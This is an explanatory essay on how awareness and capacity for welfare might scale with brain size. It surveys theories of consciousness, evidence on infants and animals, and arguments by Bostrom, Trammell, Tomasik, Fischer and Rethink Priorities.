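Nobody can measure awareness directly, so claims about how it changes with brain size must rest on theories of what produces it. Four of the most discussed are recurrent processing theory, global workspace theory, integrated information theory and the higher-order theories. Most put the threshold for awareness far below the human level, if they imply a threshold at all. The exception is a demanding version of the higher-order theory, on which a creature is aware only if it can think about its own mental states.

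### Does awareness come in amounts?

A threshold requires only that some minds are aware and others aren't. A kink also requires that one aware mind can have more awareness than another, and some philosophers deny that this makes sense. Peter Carruthers argues in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, on The Brains Blog, that a mental state is either conscious or not. A patient going under an anaesthetic may be only partly awake, but being partly awake definitely feels like something. If Carruthers is right, the way to produce awareness with the fewest resources is to build the smallest mind that has any.

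Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, defend the idea that some creatures could be more conscious than others. A property can be either present or absent and also come in degrees. For example, a wire is either straight or bent, and one bent wire can be more bent than another. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2023) asks what would count as being more conscious. Hearing a louder noise doesn't make someone more conscious. Roughly, Lee thinks the amount of a graded property counts as a degree of consciousness only if being conscious consists in having some of that property. Which property that is depends on the correct theory of consciousness, but Lee argues that most theories supply one.

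There may still be no single scale of consciousness. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016) that states such as dreaming and sedation differ in several respects at once. A dreamer may have vivid experiences but hardly be able to reason about them, while a lightly sedated person has duller experiences but reasons better, so neither is simply more conscious than the other.

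Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, lists five ways in which experience can be greater or lesser:

- Intensity: a rock concert against a barely audible sound.
- Complexity: the sight of a Paris street against a smell of mint. This is close to what the economist Philip Trammell calls experience size.
- Determinacy: a tomato seen straight ahead against one at the edge of vision, whose shape and colour are vaguer.
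- Access: how much of an experience the creature takes in and can use in thought and action.
- Repertoire: how many different experiences the creature is capable of having.

Pautz disputes the claim that a quantity called Φ (phi) measures the amount of consciousness in a system, because it is unclear what "amount" means. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who created integrated information theory, can't mean intensity or complexity, since he thinks that someone staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious. He can't mean determinacy or access either, because those have upper limits and Φ doesn't. The range of experiences a person can have is also a poor fit, because someone looking at a white screen could lose the sense of smell without any change in what they are experiencing at that moment. Pautz writes that until Tononi and his colleagues explain what they mean, they might as well say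 that Φ measures the "bling-value" of consciousness.

Pautz's five dimensions of awareness could grow very differently with brain size. Seeing a busy street presumably takes more neurons than smelling mint, but a small animal might feel pain as intensely as a large one. Access reaches its maximum when a creature takes in everything in its experience, which is easier if the experience is simple. Access could therefore plateau well below human brain size.

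### Feedback loops and very small networks

Recurrent processing theory comes from the neuroscientist Victor Lamme. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas of the brain, and each area picks out more complex features than the one before. Lamme holds that this sweep is unconscious and that awareness begins when the later areas send signals back to the earlier ones and the two keep exchanging them. In his experiments, suppressing the feedback removed awareness of the image.

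Taken literally, this theory puts the threshold extremely low. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, point out that two neurons connected to each other already form a feedback loop. Other theories, they add, would need only three connected neurons if synchronised firing is enough for consciousness, or seven if it is enough that neurons compete and the winner settles into a stable exchange with its inputs. They argue that, for each theory, some tiny network meets the conditions, but nobody would want to call it conscious.

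Defenders of these theories can add further conditions, but Herzog and colleagues think that small networks can meet those too. Attention requires only extra input from a few more cells. Adding cognition doesn't solve the problem either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 faster than most people, presumably without being aware of anything. Requiring a minimum number of neurons would create a threshold in size. Against this, Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. There is no obvious reason why this line should be conscious if three neurons in a line are not.

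A very small network could meet a requirement for complex connections. Herzog and colleagues describe nine neurons in three weakly linked clusters, where each neuron can be in a great many states. The three neurons in a cluster reach a shared state through a rapid series of majority votes, and the network then scores highly on a measure of complexity that Tononi proposed with Gerald Edelman in 1998.

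Lamme accepts that small networks are conscious to a very small degree. Herzog and colleagues reply that it is then unclear how to count minds. Connecting two conscious networks of three neurons each could produce one mind, two, or several overlapping ones. Another reply to the small-network problem is that feedback produces awareness only as part of a suitable brain. Herzog and colleagues partly agree, since they think that feedback and complexity are probably necessary and that the theories are missing something. The missing condition could involve size, but nothing in the argument suggests a size near ours. In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) later made the small-network problem one of the tests they think any theory has to pass.

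On Lamme's theory, an insect with feedback loops in its brain is probably aware, as is a human, and a giant mind would be too. The theory has no rule for how much awareness each would have. If the amount were the number of neurons taking part in feedback, and that number were proportional to brain size, minds of every size would produce the same awareness per neuron.

### A workspace with limited room

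In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes, such as recognising faces or following a tune, run in the brain at the same time without awareness. They compete for entry to a workspace that has room for very little at once. The workspace broadcasts whatever enters to the rest of the brain, so that the person can remember it, talk about it and plan around it. On this theory, being aware of something means that it is being broadcast in this way. Stanislas Dehaene and others developed a neuronal version, in which the broadcast starts with "ignition", a sudden burst of activity that links the prefrontal cortex with other areas.

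To have a global workspace, a mind needs several specialised processes and a way to share the result of one with all the others. Two neurons are too few, but an insect's brain may be large enough. Global workspace theory probably doesn't imply a sharp threshold. Pautz notes that the condition "accessible" is so vague that animals didn't first meet it at any definite moment in evolution.

The workspace's limited capacity matters more for giant minds. Suppose a brain ten times the size of ours had ten times as many specialised processes but only one workspace like ours. Most of the extra processing would be unconscious, and the giant might be aware of no more at any moment than we are. Broadcasts would also take longer to cross a larger biological brain. Awareness per unit of resources would then be highest in the smallest mind with a proper workspace, which is probably much smaller than a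 human mind. A designer could avoid this by enlarging the workspace along with everything else, but the theory doesn't specify how much awareness that would add.

### Why wiring matters more than size for integrated information

Tononi's theory starts from features that he takes every experience to have, such as being unified and being specific. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains how the theory gets from these features to a measurement. The first step is to calculate how much the present state of a group of components, such as the neurons in part of a brain, reveals about the group's state a moment earlier and a moment later. The second is to divide the group into parts and calculate how much of that information the parts can't supply separately. This is the group's integrated information. According to the theory, the group is conscious only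 if it has more integrated information than every other group that overlaps with it. A further calculation adds up the integrated information in the relations among all the group's parts to give Φ, the amount of consciousness.

In Tononi's theory, even a large number of neurons contributes little to consciousness if they are easy to separate. His example is the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. Its modules have few connections between them, so dividing it loses little information. He thinks this explains why people born without a cerebellum are still aware.

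The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the same feature to argue against the theory. His *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* describes a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of numbers, a kind of calculation used to correct errors on DVDs. Every large set of outputs depends heavily on every large set of inputs, so there is no good place to divide the system, and its Φ is enormous. With about 10^14 numbers in the list, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Tononi replied that such systems are conscious, and that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates would be.

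The grid's Φ grows with its size because cutting a larger grid in two breaks more connections. As Aaronson explains in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, a line of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is, while a square grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n. Cutting a line in two breaks one connection, but cutting a square grid down the middle breaks 100 if it has 10,000 gates and 1,000 if it has a million. An expander is a network so thoroughly connected that the number of broken connections is proportional to its size.

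| Wiring | Φ of n gates | Φ with 100 times as many gates | Φ per gate with 100 times as many gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | roughly constant | about the same | a hundredth |
| Square grid | about √n | 10 times | a tenth |
| Expander | proportional to n | 100 times | the same |

Φ grows as a power of system size, with an exponent of 0 for lines, 0.5 for grids and 1 for expanders. If Φ is what matters, small systems are the best use of resources for lines and grids, while size makes no difference for expanders. A large enough grid can still exceed a human brain's Φ. Even if a brain had one bit of Φ for each of its 16 billion cortical neurons, a grid of about 2.6 × 10^20 gates would match it.

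The exponents also depend on the version of the theory, and Aaronson used an older definition of Φ. In the current version, every part that can't be divided without losing information contributes to the total. A chain of n units has n(n + 1)/2 unbroken stretches, so doubling its length nearly quadruples the number of possible contributions. Unless the contributions shrink quickly as the chain gets longer, Φ grows faster than size, and giant minds are the best use of resources.

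Aaronson thinks integrated information theory is wrong because it implies that a grid of logic gates would be conscious, and a definition of consciousness has to fit the clearest cases before anyone can trust it on the difficult ones. Tononi replies that the theory should be tested against facts about the brain, not intuitions about grids. Barrett and colleagues argue that a grid of inactive gates would have only an unchanging experience of empty space, however high its Φ, and that a high Φ therefore shouldn't be equated with more consciousness. This weakens Aaronson's objection, but it leaves the theory without a single figure for comparing small minds with large ones.

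### Could a large brain split into several minds?

Exclusion, the rule that overlapping groups can't both be conscious, has strange consequences. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* gives the example of people at a workshop who communicate so intensely that the group's integrated information exceeds that of each member. The group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious. Similarly, if a billion humans gradually joined their minds, at some point a single mind would replace the billion.

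Exclusion could also have the opposite effect and favour a particular size. Suppose neurons are densely connected within regions about the size of a human cortex, but connections between these regions are sparse. In a brain ten times the size of ours, each region could be more integrated than the whole, and the brain would contain ten human-sized minds instead of one larger mind. Smaller groups of neurons within a region would have no awareness of their own, because the region would exclude them.

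This would be a local maximum of integration at human scale, though it wouldn't give human-sized brains a clear advantage over larger ones. The giant brain would use ten times the resources of a human brain and contain ten minds like ours, so it would be just as efficient. Human-sized brains would be more efficient than smaller ones only if awareness grew faster than resource use up to that size.

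Herculano-Houzel's figures suggest that larger primate brains rely more on local connections, but they don't show at what size a brain would split. Nobody can currently calculate that size. Barrett and colleagues explain that the theory's formulas need the probability of a system's next state given only its present one, whereas a brain's next state, as researchers usually model it, also depends on its earlier states. Φ is therefore undefined for brains, and nobody has computed it for any real physical system. Researchers use substitutes, such as measuring how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. This measure falls reliably in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, but no known formula links it to Φ. The size at which a brain splits would also depend on its wiring, and someone designing an artificial mind could add more long-distance connections.

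### The 2025 test of two theories

Supporters of the workspace and integrated information theories have tested their predictions against each other. They and a group of neutral researchers first agreed on what each theory predicted and what would count against it. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people clearly visible images for varying lengths of time and recorded brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head, and electrodes inside the skulls of some patients.

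Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, because the workspace would have to update its contents. The second burst didn't occur. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later discussion of the test, argues that poor sensitivity can't explain the missing burst, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but Ferrante and colleagues didn't find that. Each theory got some other predictions right. For example, integrated information theorists correctly predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last about as long as the image.

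The experiment couldn't show how awareness changes with brain size, because all the participants were human and all of them saw the images. But if neither theory can yet predict what happens in a human brain when a picture disappears, there is little reason to trust what either implies about a mind a million times smaller or larger. The missing burst is also a problem for anyone who bases a human-level threshold on our large prefrontal cortex. Some higher-order theorists expect the prefrontal cortex to supply the content of what we see, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that they share the workspace theory's prediction.

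### Thinking about one's own mind

People often perceive things without being aware of perceiving them. A driver on a familiar road may brake and steer correctly for miles and remember none of it afterwards. Higher-order theorists, of whom the philosopher David Rosenthal is the best known, hold that the driver's perception of the road is conscious only if he also has a second mental state that represents him as having that perception. He usually doesn't notice this second state.

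The best case for a threshold near the human level is that the second state may require abilities only humans have. If that state is a thought, the creature needs concepts to think it. Thinking "I am seeing red" requires some concept of seeing, and it is far from clear that any animal except humans has one. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls goes further and requires thoughts with a language-like structure, which allow a creature to examine and correct its own plans. In IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, William Lycan, another higher-order theorist, grants animals perceptual consciousness, which he thinks comes in degrees, but he separates it from awareness of one's own mental states. Conscious Entities' *degrees of consciousness* (2019), a commentary on Lycan's view, suggests that this awareness is found mainly, if not only, in humans.

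On the demanding view, awareness requires the ability to think about one's own mind, so humans have it and insects don't. A giant mind would have it too, but once a creature has the necessary concepts, extra neurons don't obviously make its states more conscious. Awareness would then have a threshold followed by a plateau, which favours human-sized minds if humans only just pass the threshold.

But this threshold is an ability, and a smaller mind might have it too. People with a single cerebral hemisphere can describe their own thoughts with about half the usual cortex. A designer could presumably also build a mind that can think about mental states but lacks much of what else a human brain does. If the theory required only a simple mechanism by which one part of a brain monitors another, the threshold would be much lower. Herzog and colleagues suspect that a small network could meet the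 conditions of higher-order theories too.

### Infants

Infants are a serious problem for the demanding view. At around age four, children usually start to pass the standard tests of whether they understand that someone else can hold a false belief. Some researchers think babies have a simpler understanding of other minds much earlier, but few would say a newborn has the concept of an experience. If awareness requires that concept, newborns don't feel pain.

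Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, as if newborns were not aware of pain. In 1987, K. J. S. Anand and colleagues published a small randomised trial in *The Lancet* in which premature babies had surgery with or without the painkiller fentanyl. The babies who didn't get fentanyl had much larger hormonal stress responses and more complications. A body can react to injury without awareness, so the stress hormones don't prove that the babies were aware of pain, but few people today would accept a theory that implies they weren't.

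In *A Neural Marker of Perceptual Consciousness in Infants* (2013), Sid Kouider and colleagues showed faces very briefly to infants of 5, 12 and 15 months. They looked for a late electrical brain response that, in adults, appears when people report having seen something. They found a similar response in all three age groups, though it was weaker and slower at five months. The infants couldn't say what they saw, so treating the response as evidence of awareness assumes that it means the same thing in them as in adults.

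Infants also make it harder to turn the demanding view into a claim about brain size. That view puts newborns below the threshold, even though their brains are already on the human scale when measured by neurons. A newborn has nearly all the cortical neurons it will ever have but lacks mature connections and experience.

### Animals with much smaller brains

In April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It states that there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. It doesn't rank animals by how much awareness they have. The azure-winged magpie has less than 1 per cent as many neurons as a human, so a threshold near the human number would conflict with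 the declaration's judgement about birds. If bees are aware, the threshold is no higher than about a ninety-thousandth of the human number.

The declaration is expert opinion, and its weight depends on the experiments behind it. For *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained two carrion crows to signal whether they had seen a faint flash. The crows sometimes signalled "yes" and sometimes "no" to flashes of the same brightness. Early activity in the recorded neurons mostly followed the brightness of the flash, while later activity followed the crow's answer. This resembles what happens in the brain when humans do or don't notice a faint stimulus, although an animal could conceivably learn to give such answers without being aware of anything.

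The evidence is weaker for insects. In experiments published by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues in 2022, bumblebees avoided uncomfortably hot feeders when cooler ones offered equally sweet sugar water, but used the hot ones more when those were sweeter. The bees were weighing heat against food, so their avoidance was more than a fixed reflex. Simple machinery can also make such trade-offs, so this supports only a possibility of awareness.

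To make these judgements more systematic, Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, who helped to write the declaration, argued in *Science* in 2025 for looking at many markers at once, since no single behaviour settles the matter. In *Conscious birds* (2025), Gianmarco Maldarelli and Onur Güntürkün reviewed evidence that birds' brains, despite lacking a layered cortex, have the kind of connections that workspace theorists look for. Carruthers, who once used a higher-order theory to deny that animals have conscious experience, now thinks there is no fact of the matter.

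*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. A mouse has about a thousandth as many cortical neurons as a human, so the results could show whether the brain activity that each theory links to awareness occurs in a much smaller cortex, but not how much awareness a mouse has.

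## Does capacity for welfare grow faster or more slowly than brain size?

If bees are aware, they may have welfare too, which raises the question of how much a human's extra neurons add to the capacity for it. A bee has about a ninety-thousandth of a human's neurons, and people who weight animals by neuron count give it that fraction of a human's capacity for welfare. An estimate based on what bees can do puts the fraction at about 7 per cent. The total capacity of 90,000 bees would equal that of one human under the first method and more than 6,000 humans under the second.

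### Two copies of the same brain

The simplest way to double the amount of brain is to make an exact copy. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and nobody would have a reason to object. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already. Nobody could then cause any new pain if identical brains shared an experience, which Bostrom finds unacceptable.

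A thousand separate copies therefore have a thousand times the welfare of one brain and need a thousand times the resources. But those copies are a population, and a large brain is a single thing. Bostrom addresses size more directly by imagining a computer that runs a conscious mind and is slowly divided lengthwise. Engineers slide a sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire, memory cell and logic gate, so that current flows on both sides of the sheet but never across it. When they finish, they have two complete computers running the same program and can pull them apart.

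Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when the insulation is inserted, because each half could then respond to different inputs. Moving the halves apart makes no further difference. On this view, a computer with wires twice as thick has no more experience than one with thin wires. Someone could resist this by denying that a thin sheet of insulation can double the amount of experience. Each half would then have half the original's experience, and the computer with thicker wires would have more experience than the one with thin wires.

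The result midway depends on how the engineers insulate the computer. If they completely insulate only some regions, a fragment of the experience exists twice as soon as the doubled region is large enough to be conscious by itself. If they insulate everything with a material that leaks at random, no fragment is duplicated before any other. Bostrom concludes that the number of experiences can then be a fraction. He reaches the same conclusion about a single computer with unreliable parts, which might have 0.85 of an experience. If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 in this way, the pain feels exactly the same to the sufferer, but there is less of it, in the sense that one person's pain is less than the same pain in two people.

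By Bostrom's reasoning, extra neurons add experience only if they do separate work. If we doubled every neuron in a brain but merged the signals again after each step, the brain would have twice as many neurons but no more experience. If we doubled the whole brain and kept the copies apart, there would be twice as much experience. A human brain falls somewhere between a bee brain with duplicated neurons and a collection of separate bee brains, and where it falls depends on what its extra neurons do.

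### Larger experiences

Larger brains might make each experience larger. Philip Trammell's *Experience size* (2024) defines an experience as everything one subject feels at one moment, including sights, sounds, bodily sensations and thoughts. Two equally intense experiences can differ in how much they contain.

In Trammell's first example, a surgeon restores sight to a woman's blind eye. She sees everything she saw before and more, and the things she could already see don't look any smaller. Similarly, a person who has recently lost an arm, and has no phantom sensations, has a smaller field of bodily feeling than before. Gaining weight doesn't enlarge this field, because it adds skin but no sensory neurons, so an ice bath is presumably about as unpleasant as it was before.

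An ache in both arms is worse than an ache in one, even if neither arm hurts more intensely than the other. Trammell infers that the welfare in an experience depends on how good or bad each part feels and on the experience's size, meaning how many parts it has. In the version he likes best, the total welfare is the sum of the welfare in each part. On that view, a fly could feel despair as intensely as a person does and still have far less welfare at stake, because its whole experience is much smaller.

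This doesn't yet show that welfare grows quickly with brain size. Trammell allows that two aching arms might be only 1.5 times as bad as one. If every doubling of an experience multiplied its welfare by 1.5, welfare would grow as size to the power 0.58, and small minds would be the better use of resources. Larger brains also may not have larger experiences. A rabbit has a much smaller brain than a human but a wider visual field, since it can see almost all the way round its head. Human vision is sharper, but Trammell treats sharpness as distinct from size.

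Trammell has a separate argument for fast growth. Suppose each half of a divided brain has nearly as much capacity for welfare as the whole. One cut then almost doubles the total, and more cuts, with the pieces rebuilt into the brains of smaller animals, would raise it further. But enough cuts would leave a heap of disconnected neurons with no welfare. Trammell finds it suspicious that cutting should first create value and then destroy it. He thinks it more natural that every step towards the heap loses some value, which would mean that capacity for welfare grows faster than the number of neurons.

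The pattern he finds suspicious is just a peak in value per neuron, and such peaks are common. Splitting a huge company into ten smaller ones may increase what its staff produce, but splitting it into thousands of unorganised individuals would not. Brains would show a similar peak if capacity for welfare appeared at a threshold size and grew slowly beyond it.

If the argument works, it counts against a peak at human size as much as against a peak at insect size. Anyone who believes human-sized minds are the most efficient has to say that cutting up a giant mind creates value until the pieces are as large as we are, and destroys value after that. Trammell accepts that on his view artificial minds only slightly larger than ours could have much greater capacities for welfare, which he expects most people to find unintuitive. He also concedes that our lack of concern for insects, which seems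 to support fast growth, may come from a bias towards minds like our own.

### Many minds in one brain

A large brain could also have more welfare because it contains more than one mind. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, set out the argument in two premises. The first is that some groups of neurons within a brain would be conscious if they operated alone. The second is that such a group remains conscious as part of a larger conscious system.

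People who live with one hemisphere make the first premise plausible, at least for very large groups of neurons. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, uses such cases to argue that ordinary human brains contain many minds. He assumes that whether something has a mind depends only on its own physical properties. On this assumption, if the left hemisphere is conscious after surgeons remove the right one, it was presumably conscious before, because the operation changed only its surroundings.

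Shulman applies the idea at a much smaller scale, because he thinks human brains contain many subsystems at least as complex as an insect's brain. Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. If every 10,000 neurons in a human brain formed a conscious subsystem, there would be 8.6 million of them. Fischer and colleagues calculate that even someone who gave only a 5 per cent probability to each premise, and another 5 per cent to the figure of 10,000 neurons, should expect about 1,076 conscious subjects in each human brain. If each of these probabilities were 20 per cent, the expected number would be 68,801.

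If the subsystems don't overlap, their number is proportional to the number of neurons, and so is the welfare they add. If they do overlap, their number grows much faster. If a brain of 100 modules would still be conscious without any three of them, there are 161,700 ways to leave out three, and on the second premise each remaining set of 97 is a conscious system. A brain twice as large that could lose the same proportion, six modules out of 200, would contain about 82 billion such systems. If each one counted fully, welfare would grow exponentially with brain size. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the second premise, or to deny that minds sharing nearly all their neurons count separately.

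Fischer and colleagues reject an earlier step in the argument. On the usual functionalist view, a state is conscious because of how it relates to the senses, to behaviour and to other mental states, so having enough neurons doesn't by itself make a system conscious. A fruit fly's 200,000 or so neurons evolved to run a whole fly, whereas a group that size in a human brain evolved to do a small part of a much larger job, such as making vision more precise. Fischer and colleagues also point out that researchers test theories of consciousness mostly on people who can report their experiences. A process that reliably accompanies consciousness in a whole person may not produce it in a part of the brain that can't report anything. Integrated information theory contradicts the second premise, since it doesn't allow overlapping systems to be conscious at the same time.

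The argument also strengthens the case that small animals have minds. If 10,000 neurons are enough for a mind inside a human head, they are probably enough inside a mite. Fischer and colleagues cite estimates that the average human body carries 1.5 to 2.5 million mites, which together have about 1 per cent as many neurons as the person's brain. Counting subsystems gives the person more weight than all the mites combined, but roughly in proportion to neurons, so neither large nor small brains get more weight per neuron.

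Even a brain full of small minds might not suffer in proportion to its size when it is hurt. On his website Reducing Suffering, the writer Brian Tomasik imagines a human brain made of a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are suffering at any ordinary moment. A punch in the face raises the number to 200,000, so it adds suffering in only a tenth of the parts. Over a lifetime, however, the brain still contains a million times as much suffering as one such insect. Tomasik calls the numbers contrived, but a doctor deciding which injury to treat needs to compare the suffering each injury adds, while someone deciding what size of mind to create needs to compare lifetime totals.

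### Small brains with much at stake

Tomasik also gives several reasons to think that welfare grows slowly. One is that a signal's importance may depend on the mind it occurs in. He imagines Harry, a human, exercising. At first, 500 neurons signal pain in his knee, but the number falls to 50, and Harry decides that the knee is fine. Sam, a snail, is moving towards something he wants, and five neurons signal that he likes it. An experimenter then gives him a shock that makes 50 neurons signal pain. Harry barely notices his 50 pain signals, but Sam's 50 may be one of the worst experiences he can remember.

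If only a signal's strength relative to the rest of the mind matters, brain size makes no difference, and the worst moment for Sam the snail is as bad as the worst moment for Harry the human. Shulman objects that we can't infer from Harry's choices how intense his feelings are. If all his pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, he would still make mostly the same choices, but he would remember his earlier feelings as stronger. Tomasik answers that Sam would remember the same thing if his feelings weakened, so memory only lets a mind compare its present feelings with its past ones. Neither argument provides a way to compare Harry's feelings with Sam's. Trammell thinks that Sam's shock could fill his whole experience and still matter less, because there is less experience to fill.

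Tomasik also observes that each animal acts as a single agent with one set of goals. A human has more neurons than a fly but still only one life to lose, and a fly loses everything it cares about when it dies. This reasoning gives absurd results for very simple systems. Many computer processors contain a branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which instruction will come next. One could describe it as an agent whose only goal is to guess correctly, so that a wrong guess is nearly the worst thing that can happen to it. The same reasoning would then make a wrong guess about as bad as a zebra being torn apart. Tomasik considers setting a minimum complexity and treating every agent above it equally, but he prefers a weight that rises gradually with complexity.

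His other reasons concern efficiency. A bee's abilities have to fit into a tiny brain, while a human brain has room for redundancy and for whole regions that have little to do with pain. A single neuron may therefore contribute more to a bee's capacity for welfare than to a person's. Researchers have counted 59 distinct behaviours in worker honeybees, more than the 22 counted in moose or the 44 in De Brazza's monkeys, though fewer than the 123 in bottlenose dolphins. Different researchers may divide up behaviour differently, and an animal could do many things without feeling much. But the counts make it hard to believe that capacity for welfare grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

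There is an argument that capacity for welfare must grow at least a little with brain size. Robert Wiblin, whom Tomasik quotes, asks us to imagine a "Mouse+", which has everything in a mouse's brain and much more. Presumably the additions are worth something. But that would be true even if doubling a brain's size increased its capacity for welfare by only a tenth of a per cent, so the argument doesn't establish how fast capacity grows.

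A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but Tomasik feels that the human matters at most 100 times as much. He therefore suggests that moral weight grows as the number of neurons to the power 0.4. Someone who thought that a human mattered 10,000 times as much would get an exponent of 0.8, and someone who thought a million times would get 1.2. The exponent thus depends on a moral judgement about cockroaches, which the calculation doesn't test. Tomasik is undecided between weighting by brain size and weighting every individual equally, and he doubts that the question has an objectively correct answer.

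### Counting neurons or counting abilities

Weighting by neuron count at least uses something researchers can measure. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes how this would work in population ethics. Each individual gets a weight, so that a fish might count as a tenth of a subject, and one adds up the weights instead of counting individuals. The paper notes the awkward consequence that some humans would also get less weight than others. In some studies, adults' cortical neuron counts differ by a factor of two, but very few people would accept that one of those adults matters twice as much as another.

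There are three main reasons for using neuron counts, apart from the argument about conscious subsystems, which Fischer and colleagues treat separately. Rethink Priorities published a critique of these reasons by the philosopher Adam Shriver.

- More neurons might mean more intelligence, and more intelligence might mean more moral weight. Shriver doubts both links. We don't dismiss the pain of children because they score lower on tests, and understanding can even dull pain, for instance when a patient knows that it will soon stop.
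- More neurons might produce more feeling. Some studies have found that people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in certain regions, but others have found less brain volume in areas associated with pain. Neuroscientists can't yet read off how much pain a person feels from how many neurons are active.
- Abilities that matter for welfare might need a minimum number of neurons. They do, but bees show that the minimum can be low, so it is better to test animals for the abilities themselves.

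The evidence on the second point comes from comparing people with each other. People's brains differ in size far less than a human's and a bee's do, so a real effect of size could easily be hidden by other differences. Trammell also points out that Shriver's critique concerns the intensity of feeling, not the size of experiences. Shriver would still include neuron counts as one factor among many.

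Rethink Priorities used another method to estimate a "welfare range" for each of eleven farmed species. This is the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel at one moment, compared with the same difference in humans. The estimates assume that only pleasure and pain matter for welfare. Researchers searched the scientific literature for more than 90 traits that might indicate how richly or intensely an animal feels, such as the ability to stop doing something that no longer brings a reward. They recorded each trait as probably present, probably absent or unknown, and combined the results in several models. They adjusted the figures for the probability that each animal feels anything at all and for how fast it may experience time, which they estimated from the fastest flicker it can see.

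The table compares five of these estimates with neuron counts. The pig and octopus figures use commonly quoted totals of about 2.2 billion and 500 million neurons. The last column gives the exponent that would produce the middle estimate if welfare ranges followed a power law in neuron count.

| Animal | Neurons compared with a human | Middle estimate of welfare range (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile | Implied exponent |
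|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 1/39 | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 | 0.18 |
| Chicken | 1/390 | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 | 0.18 |
| Octopus | 1/170 | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 | 0.30 |
| Bee | 1/90,000 | 0.071 | 0–0.461 | 0.23 |
| Shrimp | about 1/1,000,000 | 0.031 | 0–1.149 | 0.25 |

All five exponents are far below 1. If we take them at face value, small animals have much more capacity for welfare per neuron than large ones. Adjusting for the probability that an animal feels anything raises the exponents, because it reduces the figures for bees and shrimp the most.

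But the method could hardly have produced an exponent near 1. Weighting by neurons gives a shrimp a millionth of a human's capacity, whereas counting traits gives an animal with even one trait out of a hundred a hundredth. *Is now the time to add to RP's great work?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that the scoring system made tiny weights very unlikely. Rethink Priorities did lower the weights in one way, by treating missing data as evidence against an animal. It calls the results placeholders, and the percentiles are wide enough that a shrimp's welfare range could be zero or larger than a human's.

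More recent work hasn't narrowed the gap between the two approaches. One commenter in the same discussion notes that Fischer's book on the project, which refines the method, puts a shrimp's welfare range at 8 per cent of a human's. The commenter thinks one in a million, the ratio of their neuron counts, would also be a reasonable estimate, though it is 80,000 times smaller. Another commenter wants researchers to develop and properly defend measures that rise with neuron count, and to find out whether invertebrates can feel unbearable pain.

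Fischer replied that he would welcome other attempts, including unfriendly ones, but would prefer a consortium to rival teams. He said that a lack of funding had delayed further work. He hopes to combine the existing data in a new way, using a statistical model that Rethink Priorities built to assess consciousness in digital systems. He also stressed that the figures compare only how intense feelings can be. *Valuing Impacts Across Species* (2024), Rethink Priorities' agenda for further research, says that any comparison has to take sides on controversial and deeply uncertain claims.

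### An ice bath after the brain is split

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. In laboratory tests after the surgery, each hemisphere can respond to things shown only to it. These patients offer the closest real comparison between one brain and two brains of half the size.

According to Trammell, he and Fischer agree that the operation produces two streams of experience, and are willing to call them two people. They disagree about how bad it would be to put the patient in an ice bath. Fischer thinks that each of the two people can still see, feel cold and be miserable about as intensely as the original person could. On this view, each has perhaps 0.99 times the original capacity for welfare, so the bath is 1.98 times as bad as it would have been before the operation. Trammell thinks that each person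 feels the cold on only one side of the body, so each experience is about half as bad. He guesses that the total is about 0.99 times as bad as before the operation, because some complex kinds of discomfort may need both hemispheres. He and Fischer had discussed a more gruesome example, and Trammell assumes that Fischer's view of it carries over to the ice bath.

Fischer and Trammell disagree about whether an equally intense feeling is worse when it fills more of an experience. On Fischer's figure, halving a brain leaves each half with 0.99 of the welfare, which means that capacity for welfare grows as brain size to the power of about 0.01. On Trammell's, each half has 0.495 of the welfare, and the exponent is about 1.01. If every further halving worked in the same way, down to the size of a fruit fly's brain, a human would have only about 1.2 times a fly's capacity for welfare on Fischer's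 figure, and about 520,000 times as much on Trammell's.

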